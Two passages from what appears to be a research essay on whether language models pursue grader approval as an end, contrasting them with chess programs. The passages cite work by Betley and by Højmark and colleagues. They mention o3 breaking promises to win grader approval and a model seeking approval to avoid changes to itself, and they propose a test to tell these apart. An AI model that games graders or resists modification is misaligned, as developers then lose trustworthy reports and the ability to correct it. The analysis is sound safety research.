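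In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing language models in terms of many internal computations that can each become active in particular contexts and gain influence through training. If this is accurate, a language model may have no single weight on the grader's approval that corresponds to a game-playing program's weight on material. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation. A model might rely on simple habits to please users in ordinary conversation but reason about graders when a task resembles its training.

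A language model can reason about the consequences of an action, but it usually has no exact result, like checkmate, that overrides its estimates. In chess, the rules that supply the reward also define winning, so a program that pursues the reward can't be pursuing the wrong goal. But a grader can approve work that its developers would reject.

Researchers can still apply the usefulness test to behaviour. The late version of o3 seldom broke its promise once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so breaking promises was largely a means. The grader's approval is more likely to be an end. But a model may also seek approval for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself, and Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between the two cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to make approval useless to the model and see whether the model still sought it.
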